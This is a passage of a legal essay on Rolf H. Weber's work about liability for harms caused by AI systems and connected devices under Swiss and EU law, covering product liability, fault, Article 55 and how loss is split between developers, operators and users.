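# Rolf H. Weber on liability for harms caused by AI and autonomous systems

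## Rolf H. Weber and the liability rules he writes about

Liability law determines when one person must pay for harm that another suffers. Most of its rules developed around people and the things they own, drive or sell. These rules are hard to apply to AI systems and other autonomous machines, because several firms may have contributed to one system and its behaviour can change after it leaves the factory. Rolf H. Weber, a Swiss legal scholar, has written on this problem since the mid-2010s, first on contracts that computers conclude for their owners, then on networked household and industrial devices, and later on AI.

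Weber, born in 1951, was full professor of civil, business and European law at the University of Zurich from 1995 to 2016 and is now professor emeritus there. According to the University of Zurich's *Rolf H. Weber* page, he is also counsel at the law firm Bratschi and a member of the Appeals Board of the SIX Swiss Exchange. Legal Anthology's *Rolf H. Weber, Editor and Author* lists his main fields as internet and information technology law, competition law, and international business, financial and trade law, but does not include accident law. He approaches liability largely through contract law, and in 2000 he published the volume on the consequences of not performing a contract in the *Berner Kommentar*, a standard commentary on Swiss private law. According to a University of Zurich biography, he has also served the Swiss government as an expert on blockchain, the shared-ledger technology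 behind Bitcoin.

### Four routes to compensation

In *Liability for cybersecurity breaches and IoT*, a talk in Geneva, Weber (2019) named three traditional liability concepts: contract liability, product liability and general tort liability. Tort law covers wrongs outside contract, and general tort liability is based on fault. Weber did not list a fourth route, strict liability, though Swiss law has long applied it to cars and other dangerous things. His *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), a journal article on AI regulation, presents strict liability as something the legislature might extend to AI. The four routes differ in what the injured person must prove and whom they can sue.

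An injured person who had dealings with the other party would naturally start with a contract claim. She must show that a contract existed, that the other party did not perform it properly, and that she suffered a loss as a result. She does not have to show carelessness, because Article 97 of the Swiss Code of Obligations requires the other party to prove that it was not at fault. Weber's chapter in Schulze and Staudenmayer's *Digital Revolution* (2016) gives the example of a heating-oil tank with a sensor. When the oil runs low, a computer picks the cheapest supplier and places an order. Suppose the supplier accepts, delivers three weeks late in January, and the householder's pipes burst. She has a contract claim against the supplier, assuming that the automatic order counts as hers (Weber found no case law on the point). She has no contract claim against the sensor's manufacturer unless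 she bought the sensor directly from it. The parties can also shift liability in advance through their terms, although businesses have much more freedom to do this with each other than with consumers.

Fault-based liability needs no contract. Under Article 41 of the Code, anyone who unlawfully harms another, by intent or by carelessness, owes compensation. The injured person can therefore sue far more people than under contract law, but the burden of proof is heavier. They must prove the harm, its cause, its unlawfulness and the defendant's fault. To prove carelessness, they must establish the duty of care, meaning the precautions the law expects of a person in the defendant's role, and show that the defendant fell short of it. This is easy when a cyclist rides through a red light and breaks a pedestrian's wrist, because everybody knows the cyclist should have stopped.

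It is harder to say what the maker of a networked doorbell should have done about a burglar who hacks it. COHUBICOL's *Legal Protection by Design* (2020), a set of teaching slides, covers such security failures. To get either damages or a court order making the company change its practices, the victim must prove that it breached its duty of care. The slides describe damages as much less effective than a court order, partly because the loss is also difficult to prove.

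Under Swiss law, harm to a person's body or property is unlawful as such, but a purely financial loss is unlawful only if the defendant broke a rule meant to prevent losses of that kind. Someone whose software orders the wrong goods or pays the wrong account will therefore usually have to rely on a contract. Weber's early work is mostly about these losses. A neighbouring provision, Article 55, makes employers pay for harm their employees cause at work unless the employer proves that it took all due care. Swiss courts have stretched this article to cover manufacturers, a development Weber draws on in 2022.

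Under product liability, the injured person must prove the harm, a defect in the product, and that the defect caused the harm, but need not prove fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The producer is liable, and importers and firms that sell the goods under their own brand also count as producers. A shop is liable only if nobody can identify the producer. If the handle of a new kettle comes off and boiling water scalds a guest, the guest can claim from the manufacturer without showing that anyone made a mistake on the assembly line, even if somebody else bought the kettle.

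Strict liability, in German *Gefährdungshaftung*, does not require a defect either. The legislature picks out an activity that is dangerous even when everyone behaves properly, such as operating a car, and makes the person in charge of it pay for the harm it causes. If a driver faints at the wheel and the car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian need prove only the injury and that the operation of the car caused it. The claim is against the car's keeper, the person who has the car at their disposal and runs it at their own expense, and compulsory insurance covers the keeper's liability. The keeper has a few defences, such as gross fault on the pedestrian's part. The drawback is that strict liability exists only where a statute creates it.

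One accident can give a victim several claims at once. If an automated taxi injures its passenger, she may have a contract claim against the taxi company, a strict liability claim against the same company as the taxi's keeper, a product liability claim against the manufacturer, and a fault-based claim against a garage that maintained the taxi badly. With AI, it matters who counts as the developer (whoever builds the system), the operator (whoever runs it) and the user (whoever relies on it), because a victim may have a good claim against one of them and none against the others.

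### The 1985 directive and the Swiss Product Liability Act

Of the four routes, product liability is the one on which Swiss and EU law are most alike. EU directives do not bind Switzerland, because it is not a member state. Müller (2022), in *Der Artificial Intelligence Act der EU*, a companion to Weber's article in the same journal issue, treats the country as a third state with close ties to the EU's internal market. Swiss firms can still come under EU rules. Müller's example is the draft AI Act, which was to cover Swiss providers whenever somebody in the EU used their systems or the output.

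The EU's rules on product liability go back to the Product Liability Directive of July 1985 (85/374/EEC, the "1985 PLD"). Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, describes it as central to European tort law and traces most of it to an American model. Switzerland would have had to adopt the directive as a member of the European Economic Area, but Swiss voters rejected membership in December 1992. Parliament then voluntarily enacted much the same rules in the Product Liability Act of June 1993 (*Produktehaftpflichtgesetz*, or PrHG), in force since 1994.

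The Act follows the directive closely, and even the lettering of the provisions is almost the same. Article 7(e) of the 1985 PLD and Article 5(1)(e) of the Act free producers from liability for development risks, which are defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on the market. Article 7(b) of the directive and Article 5(1)(b) of the Act protect the producer if the defect probably arose only after that date. Software that learns from its users raises both issues, and these are the two Swiss provisions that Weber cites in 2022 when writing about AI systems.

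Both laws also limit what a victim can recover. They cover death, injury and damage to property in private use, but not damage to the defective product itself. Claims for property damage are subject to a threshold of 500 euros under the directive and 900 francs in Switzerland, and all claims lapse ten years after the producer put the item on the market. Germany's consumer federation, Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, objected to these limits in *Rechtspolitischer Handlungsbedarf im Haftungsrecht, insbesondere für digitale Anwendungen* (2018). It wanted to abolish the threshold, lengthen the ten-year period considerably and add consumers' data to the interests the directive protects.

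The threshold is meant to keep trivial disputes out of court. The federation objects that fault-based liability has no minimum, so a person with a loss of 300 euros can sue anyway and only has to prove carelessness as well. That seems right, and the argument also applies in Switzerland, where the Product Liability Act likewise doesn't affect claims under the Code of Obligations.

The 1985 PLD was in force when Weber wrote all the texts described below. The European Commission proposed a revised directive and a separate one on AI liability in September 2022, about eight months after the latest of these texts.

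### Weber's writings on liability and on AI, 2016 to 2022

Weber's texts on liability deal mainly with contracts and connected devices, and his texts on AI deal mainly with regulation. The two groups overlap less than their titles might suggest.

Weber wrote about connected devices before he wrote about liability. In 2010 he and Romana Weber published a book on the legal side of the Internet of Things (IoT), the network of physical objects that collect and exchange data. His liability writings begin with "Contractual Duties and Allocation of Liability in Automated Digital Contracts", a chapter in Schulze and Staudenmayer that came out of a workshop in Münster in October 2015. In it Weber asks which party bears the loss when a partly or fully automated contract goes wrong. Much of the chapter concerns electronic signatures, secure transmission and the technology of such contracts, and about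 four of its 25 pages deal with allocating risk and liability.

Three texts on liability followed in 2017. *Liability in the Internet of Things*, in the *Journal of European Consumer and Market Law*, turns from contracts to the question of who is liable for the devices themselves. In an article for Jusletter IT, a Swiss journal on law and information technology, Weber asked how well the existing instruments of liability law suit a digital world. According to the editors' summary, he concluded that digitisation makes it necessary to reassess the framework. "New Liability Patterns in the Digital Era", which Weber wrote with Dominic N. Staiger, his research assistant on the Münster chapter, discusses how digital technology changes who is liable. It is chapter 9 of Jougleux, Markou and colleagues' *EU Internet Law* (2017), in the part on consumer protection, directly after a chapter on product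 liability for digital products.

In 2018 Weber returned to contracts with an article in the Swiss journal *sic!*, "Smart Contracts: Vertrags- und verfügungsrechtlicher Regelungsbedarf?". A smart contract is a program that automatically carries out the terms of an agreement, for instance by releasing the payment once tracking data show that a parcel has arrived. Weber asks whether contract law and the law on transferring assets need new rules for such programs. Liability is a side issue here, but he later cites the article for the idea of risk spheres, which holds that each party answers for the risks that arise in the area it is best placed to control.

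Weber devoted his Geneva talk of 20 June 2019 to who is liable for security failures in connected devices, and under which rules. His slides show little of his reasoning because they consist almost entirely of keywords. Under contract liability, for example, "risk spheres concept" appears directly above "cheapest cost avoider concept". The second concept means that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The two concepts can assign the loss to different parties, and the slides don't cover that case.

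From 2020 Weber writes about AI, and liability becomes less prominent. With Simon Henseler, he published "Regulierung von Algorithmen in der EU und in der Schweiz" in the *Zeitschrift für Europarecht* (EuZ), on how the EU and Switzerland regulate algorithms and where rules are missing. In 2022 he cited the article on discrimination, transparency and data protection but not in his pages on liability, so it probably emphasizes those topics more than liability. In *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* (2021), Weber asked how the law should respond to algorithmic decision-making and argued for combining binding law with "soft law", meaning guidelines and self-regulation without state enforcement. The abstract mentions non-discrimination, human rights and transparency, but not liability.

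Weber's January 2022 article in the EuZ, "Künstliche Intelligenz: Regulatorische Überlegungen zum 'Wie' und 'Was'", also starts from regulation. He asks which approach to AI would suit Switzerland, and prefers a framework act that amends existing statutes over copying the EU's draft AI Act. Liability is the last of five topics he thinks need attention, after discrimination, transparency, manipulation and data protection, and it takes up less than two of the article's 18 pages. He deliberately kept all five discussions short because other scholars had already covered these topics and a three-year research project was about to examine them in detail. The liability pages therefore draw largely on the work of Swiss colleagues, above all Melinda Lohmann, Walter Fellmann, and Nadja Braun Binder and her co-authors. Even so, those pages are the most direct treatment of liability for AI in any of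 these writings.

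## Checking whether existing law covers the harm

Someone injured by an AI system would normally try product liability first. If what caused the harm was not a product, or was not defective, the victim has to rely on fault-based liability instead. Weber covers these points in about the same order in his 2022 article, usually in a sentence or two each.

### Software as a product

Weber writes that traditional liability rules, and product liability in particular, are tied to physical goods, whereas services and software have no physical form. Article 3 of the Swiss Product Liability Act defines products as movable things and electricity. The Act covers a robot lawnmower that runs over somebody's foot, since the mower is a movable thing and the software is part of it. It is unclear whether the Act also covers control software that people acquire separately, such as an autopilot program that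 a hobby sailor downloads for her boat, and Weber treats this as the main question. He reports growing support in Switzerland for the view that such software is a product or a component of one, which would bring all software under the Act.

The support comes from legal scholars, whose opinions do not bind the courts. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Braun Binder, Burri and colleagues, 2021), an article on where Swiss law needs to change, cites nine works in favour and two textbooks against. Property law reserves the word "thing" for physical objects. Braun Binder and colleagues argue that product liability law should read the term differently, by asking whether software can create the sort of danger that products create. It plainly can, and delivering an autopilot as a download does not make it safer. An opponent could reply that Parliament named electricity because it thought intangible things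 would otherwise fall outside the Act. Braun Binder and colleagues want Parliament to write their reading into the statute, although they think it is already correct.

Opinions on the 1985 PLD varied as well. In 2020, COHUBICOL found it unclear how far the directive covered software, and thought it probably did not cover updates, because the defect must be known or knowable when the product goes on the market. Giovanella (2020), in *Can 'Things' Be Defective Products?*, reviewed the case law of the EU's Court of Justice on "product" and "defectiveness" and concluded that the directive applies to connected devices if courts read it in light of its purpose. Her case is easier than the sailor's because a connected device is a physical object. The revised PLD of 2024 has since settled the point for the EU by naming software as a product.

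Digital services are harder to bring under the Act. Weber says only that their classification still needs to be settled. Braun Binder and colleagues give the example of networked navigation systems, which in principle fall outside the Act because they are services. So if a live chart service sends a working autopilot the wrong depth and the boat hits a rock, the sailor probably has no product liability claim against the chart supplier.

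### Defects in systems that learn

If the autopilot is a product, the sailor must next prove that it was defective. Weber notes that the concept of a defect needs to be made more specific for AI, and refers to Braun Binder and colleagues for the details. They find the concept hard to apply to systems that are supposed to learn from their own mistakes and that users partly train after the producer has released them. Under the Act, safety depends on what people could expect when the product went on the market, and an autopilot that later learned from its owner to cut close to the shore may have been safe at that time.

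Braun Binder and colleagues answer that the learning algorithm was already in the product when the producer sold it. If the producer set no adequate limits on what the system could learn to do, the design was defective from the start. They don't accept the suggestion by two other Swiss authors, Silvio Hänsenberger and Corinne Widmer Lüchinger, that the ability to learn is itself a defect. The producer cannot excuse a dangerous trait by showing that it is typical of the technology, or even unavoidable, and people may expect a great deal of systems on which their safety depends. This approach seems workable, but a court would still need something to compare the autopilot with, perhaps a careful human helmsman or the best rival product, and Braun Binder and colleagues do not say what the comparison should be.

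The producer may then plead that the defect was an undiscoverable development risk. The Federal Supreme Court accepted this defence for a hip replacement that wore out too early (BGE 137 III 226), because nobody had published anything about such wear before the patient suffered harm. Braun Binder and colleagues think the defence should fail for AI, because specialists know in general that learning systems can do dangerous things, even if nobody can predict what one will do on a given day. The technology to prevent such behaviour is missing, which they call a "development gap", and the producer remains liable for it. They cite three works that take the opposite view.

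This disagreement matters because the defence, if it applies to AI, could excuse producers in exactly those cases where AI differs from older products. Weber doesn't take a side. He lists development risks among the producer's possible defences and cites the paragraphs in which Braun Binder and colleagues describe them, but not the next paragraph, where they reject the defence for AI.

The Act also limits property claims to property in private use, so a ferry company whose boat sinks because of the same autopilot cannot claim for the boat. Fellmann, the scholar Weber relies on for the status of software, would extend the protection to commercial users.

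### Duties of care and connected devices

A victim without a product liability claim must rely on fault-based liability and show who did what wrong. Connected devices are the subject of *Liability in the Internet of Things*. Under tort liability for these devices, Weber's 2019 slides list the distinction between goods and services, design problems, informational problems, the notion of a duty of care, and the "layers and players" of the IoT.

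A smoke alarm that works over the internet illustrates these headings. The manufacturer may have designed it so badly that it stays silent whenever the connection drops. Or the design may be acceptable, but the manual may not tell buyers that the alarm needs a connection. One firm makes the sensor, another writes the app, a third runs the server and a fourth provides the internet access. Each can say that its part worked and that it had no duty to check the others. A family whose house has burned down must find out which firm was careless before it can sue with any confidence.

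Even with a single defendant, it may be unclear how much care the law required. *Regulating Cybersecurity* (2017), an article in the Swiss journal *Expert Focus*, describes the legal exposure of businesses that suffer a cyber-attack as difficult to assess, largely because it is unsettled who is liable and what counts as due care. In 2019 Weber still listed a new design of the duty of care among the legal rules to be created. By 2022 he thought such duties could be defined in advance within traditional law. He did not formulate any, however, so his article does not help determine, for example, how many years a manufacturer must keep supplying security updates.

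### Article 55 and the Schachtrahmen decision

Long before AI became an issue, Swiss courts made things easier for victims by extending Article 55 of the Code of Obligations from employers to manufacturers. Weber dates this to a 1984 Federal Supreme Court decision known as *Schachtrahmen* (BGE 110 II 456), after the concrete frame on top of a manhole shaft. Omnilex's *Haftung des Geschäftsherrn für Schäden aus Produktemängeln* reproduces the decision.

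In October 1980 a construction worker in Reutigen, in the canton of Bern, was helping to position a 690-kilogram frame that hung from a digger by two steel loops set in the concrete. One loop tore out, and the frame fell and crushed his right foot. He spent about three months in hospital, and the accident insurer later put his loss of earning capacity at 30 per cent. His employer had bought the frame, so he had no contract with the manufacturer, and Switzerland did not yet have a Product Liability Act. He therefore sued the manufacturer under Article 55 for about 69,000 francs in damages and 15,000 francs for pain and suffering.

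An expert found three manufacturing faults: the loop sat about 35 degrees askew, so one end carried most of the load; the two ends differed in length; and the concrete did not fully enclose them. The faults were not visible from outside, and nobody knew which worker had made the frame. The cantonal court dismissed the claim. On the usual reading of Article 55, employers escape liability if they prove that they chose, instructed and supervised their staff with care, and this manufacturer's workers were experienced and knew the simple job well.

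The Federal Supreme Court found for the injured man. It agreed that the firm could rely on its workers without constantly watching them, but held that an employer must also organise the work properly and, where necessary, check the finished goods. If no suitable check exists, or if demanding one would be unreasonable, the employer must choose a design that makes an accident extremely unlikely. The court did not have to decide how the firm should have tested the loops, because a safer design was clearly available. Since 1979 or 1980 the firm itself had been bending the ends of the loops into barbs and fitting three loops instead of two, at little extra cost.

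After this decision, manufacturers find it hard to clear themselves once a faulty product has injured someone, because they should either have found the fault or used a safer design. BIICL's *Federal Supreme Court, 9 October 1984 (Schachtrahmen-case)*, a short English summary, describes "much more severe standards" than in the court's earlier *Thermostat* case and cites a folding chair case as part of the same change.

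A big advantage of Article 55 for AI is that it does not mention products. It covers whatever employees do at work, including writing faulty code. The sailor could therefore sue the software company without first settling whether a download is a thing. The ferry company could claim for its boat, and there is no 900-franc threshold. Braun Binder and colleagues observe that Article 55 often displaces the Product Liability Act in practice because of the Act's restrictions.

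The court also set limits that would help a producer of AI. It warned against judging with hindsight and against demands that no employer could meet, and it insisted on considering each business's actual circumstances. A final check reveals little about a system that keeps changing in use, so a dispute over a learning system would probably depend on whether the producer designed it with limits that hold whatever it learns. Since Braun Binder and colleagues define a defect in much the same way, the two claims would often succeed or fail together.

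Weber says that Article 55 can apply to AI by analogy, but does not explain the analogy. He may mean only that AI producers have the same duties as the manufacturer of the concrete frame. He could also mean that courts should treat an AI system like an employee, so that a company using one would pay for the resulting harm unless it proved that it had chosen and monitored the system carefully. This second reading would extend the article much further, from producers to every business that uses AI.

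### Proving what went wrong

Even under Article 55, the victim has to prove that the firm's work caused her injury. The construction worker could do this because an expert examined the broken loop and measured its ends. A learning system may leave nothing comparable to examine.

Weber describes the technical side of this problem in his chapter in Fargnoli's *Automatisierung von juristischen Entscheidungen* (2024), a conference volume on automating legal decisions. He regards the lack of transparency about an AI program's algorithms, data and methods as a fundamental problem. He writes that it is worse with self-learning algorithms, which can hardly be steered, and that it is sometimes technically difficult to explain in a useful way what a machine-learning system has done. Weber is writing about courts' use of AI and draws no conclusions about liability. But if a judge cannot find out why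 a program reached a result, an injured person without access to the program is unlikely to find out either.

Existing rights to information would be of little use to a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot, because they concern automated decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan. In 2022 Weber noted that EU and Swiss data protection laws require companies to disclose the logic behind such decisions. He said the prevailing view is that companies must reveal the basic assumptions of the algorithm but not the algorithm itself. Where disclosure conflicts with a developer's interest in secrecy, he would weigh the two interests in each case. Two years later he was more sceptical, pointing out that the information people receive is often too long and detailed for them to understand.

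The burden of proof may therefore matter more than transparency. An expert opinion for the German consumer federation, vzbv (2018), proposed that EU law should require producers to prove that their product was not defective. As a fallback, it proposed that victims should only have to show that a defect was more likely than not. Producers should also have to keep records, and the burden of proof would shift to those who did not. The revised PLD of 2024 contains some rules of this kind. Weber's 2022 pages on liability do not discuss the burden of proof, which is a serious omission given how much he emphasizes opacity elsewhere.

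### How large the gap is

In December 2019 a federal working group on AI concluded that Swiss law was in principle well equipped for the technology. Weber mentioned this view in 2022 mainly to show how much the EU's draft AI Act had since increased the pressure to act.

Scholars of American law disagree as well. According to an LSE blog post, Butler expects the IoT to make compensation easier to obtain. American courts have tended to undercompensate people for software faults because they saw the loss as purely economic. A faulty connected device, however, can also injure people or damage property. The same reasoning works in Switzerland, where purely economic losses are also harder to recover.

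Crootof, in *The Internet of Torts*, is more pessimistic. Companies can now remotely switch off a car, an alarm system or an implanted medical device, and she argues that American contract and tort law together shield them from liability when doing so injures someone. One reason is that companies exclude liability in their terms. Another is that a connected device is partly an object and partly a service, which defeats claims under the implied warranties for goods. The first reason matters less in Switzerland, because Article 8 of the Product Liability Act makes such exclusions void against an injured person. The second closely resembles Weber's point about goods and services.

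Weber introduces the subject with road traffic, where he has no doubt that something needs to be done. This is a surprising choice as far as accident victims are concerned, because the keeper of an automated car remains strictly liable, as Braun Binder and colleagues note. An injured pedestrian therefore has a claim whatever the software did. It is less certain whether the keeper's insurer can recover the money from the manufacturer, which depends on whether the software was a product and whether it was defective.

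Weber thinks courts could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty by interpretation. They could treat control software as a product, apply Article 55 by analogy and define duties of care under the existing rules. He says that digital services and the meaning of a defect still need clarification, but not whether courts or Parliament should provide it. He nevertheless concludes that liability law needs legislation. His argument would be stronger if he had described a victim who goes without compensation under the present rules. His 2022 liability pages do not mention the two most convincing examples: someone who suffers a purely financial loss through software from a company with which she has no contract, and someone who cannot prove what an opaque system did.

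## Deciding who should bear the loss: developer, operator or user

Courts and legislators that want to close a liability gap must decide whether the developer, the operator or the user pays. Weber has used two concepts for this choice. One is risk spheres, which depend on who has control. The other is the cheapest cost avoider, a concept from the American law professor Guido Calabresi, which depends on who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

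The risk-sphere and cheapest-cost-avoider concepts usually lead to the same party, since the person in control of something can normally make it safe more cheaply than an outsider. But they can lead to different parties, as when a householder leaves a networked heater running next to a curtain. The danger arises in her flat and from her conduct, so it belongs to her risk sphere. But if the manufacturer could have prevented the fire with a two-franc cut-out switch, the manufacturer is the cheapest cost avoider.

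### Automated orders and smart contracts

In his chapter in Schulze and Staudenmayer, Weber presents an early version of the risk spheres idea, writing that the party creating a risk should generally guard against it. In his example of the heating-oil tank, the sensor might report that a full tank is empty, and the computer then orders oil nobody needs. If the householder relies on data from her own device, she bears the cost. Even if the data come from an outside firm, Weber generally leaves the risk with the party that orders through the automated system. This seems fair to the oil supplier, who cannot look into the tank.

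Orders that are obviously wrong are an exception. If a private customer's computer orders 100 cakes, the baker has to ask whether she really wants them. The mistake arose on the customer's side, but the baker can stop it with a phone call, so this result fits the cheapest cost avoider concept better than risk spheres.

Weber's views on liability for electronic signatures also depend on what people can control. He thinks it unreasonable that holders are generally liable without limit for misuse of their signatures, even after a theft that was not their fault, when credit card holders pay little or nothing for fraud. Under Swiss law, which is milder, holders escape liability if they can show that they took reasonable precautions, such as keeping the PIN apart from the signature device and not using their date of birth as the PIN, which users can do themselves at almost no cost.

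In practice, contract terms often determine at the outset who bears the loss. Weber's 2016 chapter describes supply agreements between businesses that let the buyer return wrongly ordered goods free of charge, which leaves the cost with the seller. Providers of automated services instead make the system's owner accept responsibility for whatever it does. Weber expects close scrutiny of such terms when the owner is a consumer. He also doubts that automated contracts suit private individuals at all, because they mostly own cheap devices that are easier to hack.

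Weber does not settle who is liable when a law firm uses software to review contracts and the software overlooks an important clause, a case close to today's disputes about AI. The developer may have made a programming mistake, or the lawyers may not have checked the result properly. Weber says only that clear rules are needed to divide liability between them.

Weber returned to risk spheres in his work on smart contracts from 2018 onwards. In *Smart Contracts*, a talk in Sydney, Weber (2019) applied what he called the "spheres' theory" to failures of technology and programming. He also asked whether an "oracle", a service that supplies a smart contract with outside facts, counts as an auxiliary person. Under Article 101 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, a party that uses an auxiliary person to perform a contract is liable for the harm that person causes. Suppose the oracle is a parcel-tracking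 service that wrongly reports a delivery, and the program releases the payment. If the service counts as an auxiliary person, the party that used it would have to compensate the other for the loss. The rule doesn't help much when buyer and seller chose the service together, because it then belongs to neither party's sphere.

Ter-Martirosyan, in a law journal note on smart contracts, proposes that the oracle should bear primary responsibility for errors caused by inaccurate data. This is better than Weber's 2016 rule for preventing mistakes, since the data supplier can probably check the data more easily than anyone else. Weber's rule is simpler for the other party to the contract, who knows whom to claim from. The two rules can also work together if the householder pays the oil supplier and then recovers the money from the data firm, provided she has a contract with that firm.

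In Geneva in June 2019, Weber named both risk spheres and the cheapest cost avoider. He also listed shared responsibility, risk management, voluntary or mandatory insurance, and certification for new legal rules, again without arguments, so it is unclear whether he wanted all of them or was only presenting the options. In 2022, when he applied the older ideas to AI, he mentioned risk spheres but not the cheapest cost avoider.

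### Control over a system that learns

In his 2022 article, Weber discusses risk spheres as a matter of preventing harm and asks which party in the supply chain is best able to answer for a given risk. In principle it is the developer, who can best control the danger by programming carefully. The developer has less control, however, when the system can learn and its use continues to train it after the sale. Weber takes this point from Lohmann and from Braun Binder and colleagues, and does not say who should answer for the risk instead.

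A developer's loss of control over a learning system does not necessarily give the operator more control, so it is not enough reason to shift the risk to the operator. For example, a hospital supplies the training data when its diagnostic program learns from each patient, yet its doctors may not know what the program has learned. In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) write that autonomy shifts control away from users and possibly from manufacturers too, though overall they expect AI to move control towards producers. This is compatible with Weber's view because they compare an AI system with a mechanical product such as an ordinary car, where much depends on the driver, while Weber compares a learning system after release with the same system before release.

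Operators still decide where and when to use a system, and they can monitor it in use. Buiten and colleagues therefore think it appropriate for operators to bear some of the liability when they choose to hand decisions to AI. A hospital can at least decide not to use an AI program on children if the program was trained only on data from adults.

Users are in the weakest position to prevent harm, particularly if nobody has told them what the system does. The pilots' manual for the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, did not mention an automated flight-control program that ran in the background. Investigators identified the program as the immediate cause of the crashes but also found failings in pilot training and regulatory oversight. A user can't be the cheapest cost avoider for a danger she doesn't know about. The lawyers in Weber's example are better placed because they can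 read the contract themselves, although checking everything would defeat the purpose of the software.

Weber then names two ways the developer can escape liability under the Swiss Product Liability Act. One is improper modification of the system by the customer. If a warehouse disables the speed limit on its robots and one of them breaks a worker's leg, the developer can argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. Ordinary learning is a harder case. If the developer sold the robot as one that adapts to each warehouse, the customer has not modified it improperly by letting it adapt. Liability can therefore depend on what "improper" means, and Weber doesn't define it. A sensible test might be whether the customer used the system in a way the developer had invited or should have expected.

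The other defence, development risk, covers defects that were undiscoverable. The operator is unlikely to have known about such a defect either, so the loss will often stay with the victim, who might at least have had another party to sue if the customer had modified the system. Risk spheres don't justify leaving the loss with the victim very well, since an injured passer-by has even less control over the system than the developer.

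### A delivery robot

A hypothetical example, which is not Weber's, shows how the cost comparison works. A delivery robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of knocking somebody down on the pavement and causing an injury that costs CHF 100,000, so the expected harm is CHF 100 a year. A precaution that reduced the chance to 1 in 5,000 would lower the expected harm to CHF 20, saving CHF 80 a year.

The developer can achieve this by improving obstacle detection, at CHF 40 per robot per year, or the operator can do so by having staff monitor difficult crossings, at CHF 60. Either measure is worth its cost, but only one is necessary, so the developer should improve the detection because that is CHF 20 cheaper.

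| | Developer's cost | Operator's cost | Saving in expected harm | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot as sold | CHF 40 | CHF 60 | CHF 80 | Developer |
| Robot retrained by the operator | CHF 120 | CHF 60 | CHF 80 | Operator |

If the operator retrains the robot on its own routes, the developer would have to test every retrained version, which would raise the developer's cost to CHF 120. The operator's cost is still CHF 60, so the operator should now take the precaution.

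Making the wrong party liable has different consequences in the two cases. If the law makes the operator liable for the robot as sold, the operator will spend CHF 60 to save CHF 80. The pavement will be just as safe, but the precaution will cost CHF 20 more than necessary. If the law makes the developer liable for the retrained robot, the developer will not spend CHF 120 to save CHF 80. It will pay for the accidents instead, and the chance of an injury will remain five times as high as it could be. This is a good reason to take Weber's point about loss of control seriously.

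Risk spheres lead to the same answers here because the retraining took place in the operator's area. The answers would differ if the developer could add a lock for CHF 10 that kept the robot at a slow walking pace whatever it learned. The danger would still come from the retraining, but the developer could prevent it most cheaply. The cheapest cost avoider concept then seems the better guide, because a developer who never pays for the harm has little reason to add the lock unless customers ask for it.

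The comparison shows who should take the precaution, but not who should pay for the accidents that happen anyway. Even with the precaution, 1 robot in 5,000 will injure somebody each year. Under fault-based liability, a developer that took every worthwhile precaution was not careless, so it owes the injured pedestrian nothing. Under strict liability, she gets the full CHF 100,000.

### Courts rarely know the costs

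The figures in the example are much neater than any a judge would see. An expert might estimate what better obstacle detection costs, but for a new robot the chance of an accident with and without it may be unknown. Buiten and colleagues show how much a court would need to know to apply fault exactly to rare failures. They take a failure that causes €1 million of harm and has a 5 per cent probability, when the ideal would be 1 per cent. The firm's carelessness accounts for four fifths of the risk, so it owes €800,000. By the same formula, the developer would owe the pedestrian CHF 80,000 if it had sold the robot without the precaution.

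Under strict liability, the court awards the whole loss without making this calculation, and the firm decides which precautions are worth taking. In the model of Buiten and colleagues, both rules produce the same level of care in theory, but strict liability is more practical when failures are rare and harm many people at once. Strict liability also raises the firm's expected payments, which may discourage useful innovation.

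This reply is convincing about the level of care, but somebody still has to compare the parties to decide which firm should be strictly liable. A legislature could do this roughly, for whole categories of systems, without knowing the cost of each precaution. Buiten and colleagues add that choosing the wrong party matters less if the parties can bargain. If a statute made the operator liable for the robot as sold, the operator could pay the developer CHF 50 a year for better detection, and each would be CHF 10 better off.

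Bargaining should work reasonably well between a robot manufacturer and a large delivery company. It is less reliable when one side dictates the terms, as in the service contracts that Weber described in 2016. A small shop that rents one robot may have to accept liability for programming mistakes it cannot prevent, because every provider's terms require it.

### Shared control and several defendants

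Shared responsibility is one of the ideas on Weber's Geneva slides, but equal shares can make matters worse when two firms both influence the risk. If the developer and the operator of the retrained robot each pay half of any damages, the precaution saves each of them only CHF 40. Neither will take it, because it would cost the operator CHF 60 and the developer CHF 120. Buiten and colleagues also conclude that when one party's care can replace the other's, an equal split does not produce efficient care, and it would be better to make the party whose care costs less liable.

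The position is different if both firms have to act. Self-driving cars, for example, need both reliable sensors and sound software, and in the Boeing crashes a wrong sensor reading set off the flight-control program. Suppose the robot's improved detection works only if the operator keeps the cameras clean, and that each firm's part costs CHF 30. Together they spend CHF 60 to save CHF 80, which is worthwhile. If they share the loss equally, each firm spends CHF 30 to save CHF 40, but only if it trusts the other to do its part, because money spent on better software is wasted if the cameras are dirty.

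Buiten and colleagues suggest letting each party prove what it did and holding any party that cannot do so fully liable. Certification, which Weber also listed in 2019, could supply part of that proof. The developer would show a certificate for the software, and the operator would show its maintenance records. The certificate would have to cover the version running at the time of the accident, which is hard to guarantee for a system that changes every week.

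If courts cannot verify how much care each party took, and care is a matter of degree, two firms that split the compensation will both take too little care. Making each firm pay the full amount would correct this, but the victim would then receive twice her loss. Swiss law does not allow that, because damages are meant to compensate victims, not enrich them.

The injured pedestrian has a more immediate problem, similar to that of the family with the smoke alarm. The developer blames the retraining, and the operator blames the original program. If she must first establish whose risk sphere the accident came from, the concept will hurt her more than it helps.

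The best answer is to keep the pedestrian's claim separate from the division of the loss between the firms. Swiss law already largely does this. Under Article 7 of the Product Liability Act and Articles 50 and 51 of the Code of Obligations, everyone liable for the same harm is liable for all of it. The pedestrian can collect the full CHF 100,000 from the operator, who can then seek a contribution from the developer. Risk spheres and costs of prevention are much more useful at this second stage, since the firms have the contracts, the training records and the money for experts. If one firm is bankrupt, the other bears its share of the loss instead of the victim.

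Joint liability between the developer and the operator helps an injured person only if she can first show that at least one of them is liable. If the developer succeeds with the development risk defence and the operator took all due care, she may have no claim against either.

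## Choosing new rules: Weber's proposals and the EU directives

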